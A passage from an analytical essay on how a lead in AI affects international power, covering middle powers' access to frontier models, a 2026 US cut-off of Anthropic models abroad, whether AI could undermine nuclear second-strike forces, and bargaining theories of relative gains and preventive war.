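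Having the best model probably matters most in research on new weapons and sensors. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper for OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old pace, while navies would still be introducing submarines designed to hide from the sensors of the 2020s. In a case like this the value curve is closer to a step, because slightly better sensors bring little until they can find submarines reliably. The first state with such sensors gains a great deal, even if its rival is only a year behind.

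A better AI model does not by itself give a country a better military. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared an army that can't to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that systems that do well in controlled tests often fail badly against a real enemy. So the leading country may not know whether its advantage is real until it fights. That uncertainty narrows the practical difference between the best model and an adequate one, at least until the leader has had time to test its systems in war.

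### Racing to the frontier or adopting what exists

Governments disagree about strategy partly because they expect different things of these curves. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman published a framework for the disagreement in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, which Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or whether progress will be "bounded and jagged". They also ask whether followers can easily catch up, and whether China is really racing. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. Leaving China's choice aside, their advice to Washington comes down to four cases:

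| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | Even a narrow lead could be decisive, so consider a national emergency programme and the strictest export controls | A lead is brief but dangerous, so keep racing and prepare defences against AI that will spread |
| **Bounded progress** | Expect a long innovation race with lower stakes, and invest steadily in research, robotics and manufacturing | Concentrate on getting other countries to adopt American systems |

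This is a useful way to expose hidden assumptions, but it doesn't separate how fast AI improves from how much a better AI is worth. Sullivan and Feldman use superintelligence as a proxy for a lead that matters. But a follower that had fixed nearly all the flaws in its software might be fairly safe from cyberattacks by a rival with superintelligence. A lead in "bounded" AI can also be worth a lot when it doubles the number of projects a model can finish. Progress can also be bounded in one field but not in another, which is what "jagged" means.

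Their argument about easy catch-up is stronger. They say that if progress keeps compounding, arriving first matters even when rivals copy quickly, because the leader starts on the next stage sooner. This fits Leicht's point about factories. Rapid copying keeps the lag short, but if progress is fast enough, even a short lag can leave the follower permanently a generation behind.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers (countries that have capable industries and institutions but don't develop frontier AI) can still win, or even lead, the race to adapt the best AI to their governments and economies. In the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, they warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends the same for Britain and Canada, with narrower AI in farming,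 shipbuilding and health care instead of trying to build AGI.

Späth thinks the United States and China are in a race that the first to finish wins, while everyone else can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building frontier models. The software and military results give a good deal of support to focusing on adoption. A 2.8-fold rise in coding adds only 30% to releases, and in a 2024 test 20 people with AI could already do the work of 2,000, so most countries have more to gain from using existing AI well than from owning a slightly better model.

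The objection is that a country can't rely on AI that another government can switch off. Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, defines sovereignty in AI as being able to design, train, operate and secure the most capable systems, and says that access to powerful tools is not enough. Such a cutoff happened in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that it had to disable both models for every customer. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that the order made no exception for allies such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

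Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that other public models could do what the demonstration showed. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

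The order shows how little warning a dependent country might get, but the damage depends on how much value the lost capability was adding. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers lost only the difference between the best model and the next one. That loss is small for a tax office but could be serious for a team defending against attackers who have a better model. An order covering every American model would be much worse, and a country that had reorganised its hospitals or army around those models would suffer most.

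### What could a follower hold instead of parity?

Full independence in AI is out of reach for nearly every country. Späth notes that a country can buy oil from many suppliers, whereas one or two companies control several of the layers that AI depends on. Späth concludes that states can only choose the form of their dependence. A follower that can't match the leader might still try to make the leader's advantage less dangerous.

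Open-weight models are the simplest protection. Once a country has downloaded one, it can run the model on computers within its borders, and no foreign government can take it back. These models keep catching up with the frontier, which Späth compares to a rubber band and thinks is the main thing keeping smaller states close to the best AI "for now". Their lag of about four months almost certainly doesn't matter for drones, logistics and most office work, but it might matter for finding security flaws before an attacker does.

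The protection against a cut-off covers only the models a country already has. Developers can stop publishing their best weights, and leading companies are trying to prevent rivals from copying their models cheaply. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a European government that turned to them to avoid depending on the United States would depend on China for the next version. It would also need chips to run them, and might have to buy those from American companies.

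A follower with assured access could use the best models. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that access alone might keep a country economically relevant indefinitely, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and customers, most of which are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies may also keep their prices low. As a rough illustration, suppose AI developers keep a fifth of the gains and the rest spreads across countries in proportion to their output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries would get 60% of the gains. If AI developers kept four fifths, other countries would get 15%.

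A promise of access to AI is only as reliable as the supplier's reason to keep it. The same writer thinks middle powers' strongest leverage is that Washington needs them in its competition with China, and that if America denied them AI and China offered it, they should stop sending chips to the United States and turn to China. But this threat is hard to believe from a country that relies on American troops or intelligence, and carrying it out would replace one foreign supplier with another.

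Leicht thinks the only certain protection is a frontier model that belongs to the middle powers. He estimates that building one would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. He says the allies could afford this together, but no finance ministry would happily pay for a project with no clear customers. They would also need around three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and, at least initially, American coding agents, and Washington could refuse to provide either. Leicht warns that it might also retaliate with tariffs or end intelligence cooperation. He doesn't expect the project to happen. He sees every cheaper strategy, including adoption, as a bet that something will turn out well, such as open models staying close behind.

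He advises controlling something the leader can't easily do without, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. European, Japanese and South Korean firms control other bottlenecks, and AI may create more. If AI designs thousands of new medicines, for example, somebody still has to test and manufacture them. Leicht hopes such bottlenecks would create minimal mutual dependence, though he expects the United States to keep the stronger position and to have a reason to build the missing industries at home.

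Cutting off supply at a bottleneck also takes effect much more slowly than the threat it is supposed to counter. Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's models within hours of the American order. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales in reply, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, and the shortage would build up over years. Meanwhile the Dutch economy would lose both the sales and access to the AI. A country that relies on a bottleneck therefore also needs AI it can use while the shortage takes effect, most plausibly its own copies of open-weight models.

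## Can a small nuclear arsenal protect a state that falls behind in AI?

Bottlenecks and open-weight models give a follower some protection against an AI leader, and a few followers also have nuclear weapons. As long as some of those weapons would survive an attack, the leader can't invade the follower or overthrow its government without risking its own cities. China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers therefore keep this protection however far they fall behind in AI, unless AI lets the leader prevent them from retaliating.

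Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure whether nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, they argue that if it does, the winner of the race to build AGI will not rule the world, and if it does not, the danger will be grave whoever wins.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike: destroying the weapons before launch, shooting down the missiles that survive, or disabling the command systems that carry the order to retaliate. AI could help with all three. But an attacker has to be nearly certain of success, so a defender only needs to create doubt, which it can often do cheaply.

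### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so navies mostly rely on sound, and engineers have made nuclear submarines so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites used to look for submarines' wakes on the surface.

The size of the ocean makes submarines difficult to find. A sensor that can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching 40 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 127,000 sensors. If quieter submarines cut the detection range to two kilometres, it would take about 3.2 million. AI that increased the range by half would reduce either number by a little more than half, which wouldn't make up for a fivefold loss of range.

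The distance at which navies can hear submarines seems to be shrinking. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that it is falling despite better sonar and signal processing. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warming water is also reducing detection ranges in most of the areas studied. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only one, AI applied to sonar that listens without emitting sound, improves detection. Sanchez considers the gain incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

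Geography also helps protect submarines. American submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, largely alone. Chinese and Russian ones are easier to hear and stay closer to home, where aircraft, ships, mines and shore-based defences can protect them. Stefanick expects new sensors and underwater drones to help protect submarines near home sooner than they help anyone hunt them in distant waters. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

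Others expect the seas to become transparent. An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that by the 2030s sensors may reveal what is in the oceans as radar did for the skies. Pimpale imagines large constellations of satellites that would detect submarines' wakes by radar, or use pulses of light to find the submarines themselves up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

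Stefanick and Sanchez have better evidence, because they assess particular sensors against known physics. Research has shown that radar can detect a wake in certain conditions, which is far less than finding every submarine at once in all conditions. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent, but only "for now". None of these studies can rule out a method that nobody has thought of. If AI did a century of sensing research in the next 15 years, as in the scenario written for OpenAI, a 20-year forecast based on today's sensors wouldn't be much use.

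### Finding mobile launchers

AI looks more useful against missiles on trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China has paraded many of its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training a model to recognise them.

An attacker that finds a launcher may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. Suppose the launcher moves at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres.

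| Missile's flight time | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2,800 square kilometres | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 310 square kilometres | 11 |

Roads limit where a real launcher can go, so these figures are too high, but the proportions are right. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. The defender's cheapest response is to drive faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area the launcher could be in. It can also hang netting over roads, move under cloud, or build decoys. If the attacker can't tell a decoy from a real launcher, it needs as many warheads for each decoy as for a real one. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, although that would be provocative.

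MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars vastly underestimate how hard mobile launchers are to track because they implicitly assume that states will operate them badly. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, are less reassuring. They think new technologies could together allow persistent tracking of submarines, launchers and bombers, but could also help states deceive their enemies and protect their forces. The outcome therefore depends on how the two sides use similar tools, and it could differ if the defender's tools are much worse.

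Silos can't move. Accurate missiles already threaten them, and the main reply is to launch on warning, which carries the risk of false alarms.

An attacker would have to destroy the submarines, launchers and silos at nearly the same moment, and could never rehearse the attack. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. Even a president who believed this might not risk American cities by ordering a strike.

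### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A defence against intercontinental missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect them, predict their paths and hit them while they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But AI would need reliable data on enemy decoys, which rivals could corrupt by staging misleading missile tests.

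Pimpale mainly argues that AI will make such systems cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the cost advantage. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

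But a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only bring interceptors down to $1 million, the price of a missile. The example also assumes that the follower's costs don't fall at all. If the leader's costs fell tenfold and the follower's fell fivefold, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $200,000, and the defence would still be losing.

The tenfold cut in costs is uncertain. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales about 21%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to building and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove about 70%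 to 80% of the cost of building and launching.

Pimpale thinks components could get cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. This gap is evidence that large savings are possible, but the claim that AI will achieve them is a forecast.

Defences in space would also need many interceptors, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile took off. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Launching many missiles together from one place would multiply that number. Even if each missile cost $50 million, an interceptor would have to cost less than about $31,000 for the defence to break even.

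A state could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that experts don't expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, even without such weapons. A desperate state might try to smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country.

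### Disabling the command system

The attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help with this through hacking, which might disable early warning or disrupt communications. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that AI could threaten command and control even though it could strengthen cyber defence.

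The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command aircraft and several kinds of communications. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which might survive even a direct hit. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

A hacker would probably need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and an intrusion, if discovered, could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The hacker would also have to test the attack on a model of a secret system, and errors in the model could make the real attack fail. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation for minutes or hours, so its main use would be to give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

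States have also prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate if the national command appeared to be gone. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more states could adopt systems like this, or that the United States could give launch authority to people other than the president. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

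These measures make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of accidents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect nuclear powers that fear a disarming strike to take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously. A state that falls behind in AI may therefore have to accept a greater risk of launching by mistake to keep its deterrent.

The bunkers and backup procedures exist, but there is very little public evidence about cyber vulnerabilities in these programmes. Outsiders who say that AI could or couldn't break into them are therefore mostly guessing.

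### How fast would AI have to improve?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it increased military capability extremely rapidly or suddenly and undermined other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the improvement were gradual, they argue, rivals could develop their own AI and keep rough parity.

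Both conditions matter because a follower's forces can change. Winter-Levy compares the speed at which a leader turns AI progress into a usable advantage with the speed at which threatened states adapt. If the leader is faster, there is a window of vulnerability. Counting from the leader's breakthrough,

window = time to notice + time to respond − time to build

All figures in the examples below are in months. The first building time is the Trump administration's published estimate of three years for its Golden Dome missile defence. The other figures are invented.

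| Leader's breakthrough | Time to build | Time to notice | Time to respond | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space interceptors | 36 | 0 | 24 | None |
| The same interceptors, built six times faster | 6 | 0 | 24 | 18 |
| Software that finds launchers in existing satellite images | 3 | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Rivals can see a leader launching thousands of interceptors, but they may not learn that its software has become much better at analyzing images it already had. Winter-Levy therefore thinks intelligence processing could create more significant windows of vulnerability than a visible industrial build-up. A follower can shorten its response time by building decoys and dispersing its launchers before it sees evidence of a breakthrough.

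The state that leads in AI would also face delays. Its armed forces would have to test the system, change their plans and coordinate an enormous attack, and its president would have to approve it. Winter-Levy expects these delays to persist even if the technology improved overnight. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 but didn't attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack. Pimpale replies that accurate, low-yield warheads could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

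Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think this could be right but is far from obvious. Nobody can test the claim against today's engineering because it depends on what a future AI would invent.

Pimpale's argument holds even without a sudden leap. A follower could see each new satellite and interceptor years in advance and still be unable to afford a reply if each new silo cost more to build than the leader would spend to defeat it. This is a serious gap in Katzke and Futerman's first condition, which assumes that rivals can build competitive AI when progress is gradual. China probably can, but North Korea probably can't and would need Chinese help or cheap countermeasures that don't depend on AI.

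### Why small arsenals are exposed first

An attacker doesn't have to succeed completely at any one of these tasks. It could destroy most of the weapons, delay the order to launch the rest, and intercept most of those that were still launched. The table applies the same invented attack to Kristensen and Korda's estimates of usable warheads in January 2026, and shows the chance that at least one warhead arrives. In the moderate case, the attacker destroys 95% of the weapons before launch and intercepts 80% of the rest, so each warhead has a 1% chance of arriving. In the extreme case, it destroys 99% and intercepts 95% of the rest, so each warhead has a one in 2,000 chance.

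| State | Usable warheads | Moderate case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 45% | 3% |
| India | 190 | 85% | 9% |
| France | 290 | 95% | 14% |
| China | 620 | 99.8% | 27% |
| Russia | 4,400 | Almost 100% | 89% |

Even in the moderate case, which is far beyond anything demonstrated, attacking North Korea would carry almost an even chance of losing a city. In the extreme case, that risk falls to 3%, but attacking Russia would still almost certainly lead to retaliation.

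The table probably overstates the chance that a small arsenal could retaliate. It assumes that every usable warhead is ready to fire, although Kristensen and Korda count none of North Korea's as deployed. It also assumes that warheads survive or fail independently, which is least realistic for a state like Britain, whose warheads are all on submarines. A small nuclear state would therefore probably gain more from adding a different kind of launcher than from putting more warheads on the same kind. In the extreme case, doubling North Korea's arsenal would raise the chance of retaliation only from 3% to 6%.

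*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar ranking by judgement. It concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to improve its forces in time. Russia has a much larger arsenal but can barely compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its economy and armed forces will eventually become obsolete, leaving it with little influence beyond its nuclear weapons. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and they depend more on other countries. On this view, a deterrent mainly gives a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop or obtain AI.

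That conclusion is too strong. Netting, decoys and faster trucks don't require good AI, and North Korea has kept its rivals out for decades with a tiny economy. The claim becomes plausible only if the leader's technology gets so far ahead that simple countermeasures stop working, and there is no evidence yet about when that would happen.

A commenter on the essay suggests that AI could instead change how much damage the leader is willing to accept. An economy run by AI could spread its computers widely and restore lost systems from backups. The Pentagon's 1960s estimate that 100 warheads would destroy 59% of Soviet industry depended on most of that industry being in a few places, so a dispersed economy would lose less. But its people would still live in cities, and a government that cared about them would have much the same reason to be deterred as before.

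### What a surviving deterrent doesn't protect

A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are high enough to justify the risk of carrying it out. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the existence of the United States. They think that if China built AGI first, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The side with the better conventional forces would usually win conflicts of that kind. A state that led in AI might start more of them, because it could expect to win without triggering a nuclear war.

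Kroenig's logic of brinkmanship shows why small losses are hard to deter. A state that would lose 100 in a nuclear war should accept no more than a 0.5% risk of one to keep something worth 0.5. The state leading in AI could therefore make a series of small demands, none of them worth much risk to resist. Twenty concessions that each took 2% of a state's remaining influence would leave it with about two thirds of its original influence. But the leading state would also risk war each time for a small gain, and could misjudge which demand its rival would fight over. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that AI persuasion might help the leading state manage this, but that the rival's AI advisers would probably be a fairly good defence. Both suggestions are speculative.

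A small nuclear arsenal does almost nothing to protect trade. When the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the order covered Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, and nobody would expect a government to threaten nuclear war over access to software. A state leading in AI could also refuse to sell chips or medicines, or sell them on harsh terms. A follower whose share of world output was shrinking would have less to offer in return, and less money to spend on winning other countries' support.

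A state can be much poorer than its rival without submitting to it. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has given Washington much control over the issues those governments care about most. But North Korea depends on China for food and other imports, which gives Beijing influence that North Korean warheads can't remove. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it collapsed, and the cost of competing with a richer rival was probably one of the causes.

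A secure arsenal could protect a follower's territory, and perhaps its government, from an AI leader with a far larger economy. That might satisfy North Korea, whose government mainly wants to survive. But a state that also wants to defend allies, keep sea lanes open or sell in foreign markets could lose a great deal, even if none of its losses would be worth a nuclear war.

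## How does a growing gap change what states will accept?

A state that falls behind in AI could keep its territory, thanks to a secure nuclear arsenal, and still lose much of its trade and influence. Whether it would accept this depends on what it expects the gap to lead to. In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over the closely related question of whether a state should turn down a deal that makes it richer if the same deal makes a rival richer still.

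### When does a rival's larger gain matter?

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states often should. No world government protects them, so they distrust one another and try above all to stop others from improving their relative position. Grieco suggested measuring how much a state likes a deal as

utility = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

where k is the state's sensitivity to gaps. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tried the formula on a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60. With k at 0.7, the utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts, although Grieco had said that states would refuse deals that favoured their partners. It refuses only if k is above about 0.71. Lieshout also objected that a state has to compare a deal with what will happen without it. A state facing destruction will join an alliance even if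 its ally gains far more.

The formula doesn't explain where k comes from. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. On this view, a state worries about a rival's larger gain when the rival can later use that gain against it.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated. In the post's version, each player loses 15 if both cheat for three rounds, but only 3 if both cooperate. Optimists about cooperation rely on repeated rounds like these. But if one player can eliminate the other after the first round, there are no later rounds in which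 to reward or punish anyone.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) models two states dividing a territory. If a state would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the territory's value, then fighting is worth p × (1 − d) of that value to the state, and it won't accept less in a settlement. The table uses this formula to put numbers on the danger of war when a leader keeps getting stronger.

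| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share it will accept if war destroys 10% | Smallest share it will accept if war destroys 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 63% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 4.5% |

Suppose each state holds half the territory. If war would destroy little, a leader whose chance of winning rises to 90% can demand 81% of the territory, and the follower has good reason to resent the gains in strength that made this possible. If war would destroy nearly everything, the leader can't credibly demand more than the half it already has, however strong it gets. Powell (1996) concluded more generally that the probability of war depends on the mismatch between the division of benefits and the distribution of power.

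As long as the weaker side can retaliate, extra nuclear warheads hardly change what the stronger side can demand. In the SALT agreement of 1972, the United States accepted a limit of about 1,700 missile launchers while the Soviet Union kept about 2,350. This would have been reckless if having more launchers had let one side dictate terms to the other. The United States also had more bombers and more warheads per missile, so it wasn't simply accepting inferiority. Still, Congress disliked the numbers enough to ask for equal limits in future treaties.

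If AI let the leader disarm the follower, the follower would move from the right-hand column to the left-hand one. If the follower could still retaliate, the leader could use its gains without a war, for instance by cutting off software or refusing to sell medicines. Powell's example leaves out this second possibility, because its states can get more only by fighting or threatening to fight.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern for relative gains gets in the way of cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If one of three equally sized countries refuses a trade that would give it 10 and its partner 12, the partner can trade with the third country instead, and both pull ahead of the first. With only two countries, refusing would have kept them level. Developing frontier AI is close to a two-country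 contest, so relative gains should worry Washington and Beijing more than they worry Seoul or Berlin, which can choose between suppliers.

### Why did most states accept having no nuclear weapons?

If returns to nuclear warheads saturate quickly, going from none to fifty should matter far more to a state than going from 500 to 5,000. Yet nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise never to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

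Alliances explain much of this. West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons, so they weren't defenceless without their own. The United States could also use its protection to control allies. When South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States warned that the alliance was at stake, and Seoul gave the programme up.

The nuclear gap also stayed military. Owning warheads didn't help a country make cars or televisions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to civilian nuclear technology. Japan became the second-largest capitalist economy in the late 1960s without nuclear weapons. Today Germany and Japan both have larger economies than Russia, which has more nuclear weapons than any other country. A non-nuclear state could therefore accept permanent military inequality without expecting it to spread to other areas.

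Some states did not accept the nuclear gap. The Soviet Union and China, which had no protector they trusted, built their own weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 because it would not let a rival close the gap. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. It isn't clear that Ukraine could have used the warheads, since Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. But Russia broke its promise in 2014, and any state now considering a similar bargain will remember that.

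An AI version of this arrangement would be easiest for the leader's allies. American AI could help defend Japan much as American warheads do. Japan's economy is a harder problem, because a nuclear guarantee has little effect on an ally from day to day, whereas dependence on foreign AI could affect almost every industry. The United States would have to promise continued access to its AI as well as protection, and allies have had less reason to believe such a promise since the cut-off of June 2026.

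Rivals have less reason to accept such a bargain. China accepted nuclear inferiority, but not to the point of having no weapons, and a lasting gap in AI could harm it more than the lasting gap in warheads has.

### Why are the leader's promises hard to trust?

A leader might try to reassure a follower by promising not to exploit its future strength. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains why this can fail even when both sides are sincere. Both the rising state and the declining state would prefer such a guarantee to war, but they know it will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore fight now to avoid exploitation later. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power create the same problem in preventive wars, in surprise attacks, and in disputes over territory that makes its owner stronger.

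Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives the condition for a simple version with two periods. The declining state fights at once if

p₂ > ((1 + δ) ÷ δ) × p₁ + ((1 − δ) ÷ δ) × c

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, δ is the weight the declining state puts on the later period, and c is the cost of war to the declining state, in units where the whole territory is worth 1 for one period. When δ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and the rising state has a 30% chance of winning now, the declining state will attack if it expects that chance to exceed about 66% later. Even an offer of the entire territory for the first period wouldn't stop it, because it expects to lose most of it afterwards.

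With those numbers, a rising state that already had an even chance of winning could never provoke an attack, because p₂ would have to exceed 100%. That result depends on the two periods being about equally important. If the later period counted ten times as much as the first, an expected rise from 50% to just over 55% would be enough to provoke an attack, leaving aside the costs of war. The commitment problem is therefore worst when a shift in power looks permanent, as an AI lead might if growth kept widening it.

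The formula also assumes that war would not harm the declining state more than the territory could ever be worth. If it would, the state does better to lose the territory than to fight. An AI leader with nuclear weapons is therefore fairly safe from an all-out preventive attack, and a frightened follower would look for a more limited action.

In Powell's account, states may also fight because deterring a threat year after year can cost more than trying to eliminate it. This could apply to a follower that had to keep adding decoys, silos and submarines as the leader's AI improved, though the damage from attacking a nuclear-armed leader would again outweigh the savings.

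The historical evidence is mixed. Chadefaux quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, reply that large, rapid economic shifts are extremely rare, and cite an older finding that the weaker side, not the dominant one, started nearly all the major wars of the twentieth century. That rarity is less reassuring for AI than it was for steel or railways, because the worry is that AI could produce such a shift. The weaker side would then also be the one losing ground, so it would have both the weaker side's motive to act and the declining side's.

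Chadefaux argues that states can bargain over power itself. A rising state can give up some of the capability that frightens its rival, and in his basic model this option always prevents war, however large the expected shift in power. The Soviet Union made such a deal when it removed its missiles from Cuba, and the superpowers made another in 1987 when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. War remains possible when obstacles such as third parties, domestic politics or the difficulty of trading power for other things make these negotiations too hard.

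AI makes the bargain harder. Chadefaux's basic model assumes that the resources that decide wars have no other value to their owners, which is nearly true of missiles but not of data centres. The United States could destroy all its intermediate-range missiles without getting poorer, but a limit on AI chips strict enough to reassure China would also limit American income, and so remove a good part of what made the lead attractive.

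### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) claims that the fear of coming second can push states to deploy AGI even when they expect a net loss from doing so. The paper compares a nuclear first strike with AGI deployment, using the same variables for both: V is the value of the prize, I the cost of acting, D the damage from a catastrophe, and π the chance that things go well. For a first strike, π is the chance of disarming the enemy, and for AGI it is the chance that the system does what its makers intended.

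A state that doesn't launch a first strike keeps the status quo, which counts as 0. Striking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, so the state should strike only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to be worth 102 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. As in ordinary deterrence, an attack is less attractive when war would be more destructive or a first strike is less likely to succeed.

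A state that deploys AGI gets the same πV − (1 − π)D − I. But Tan assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy instead. The AGI may then go wrong and harm everyone, so waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves

V > I ÷ π

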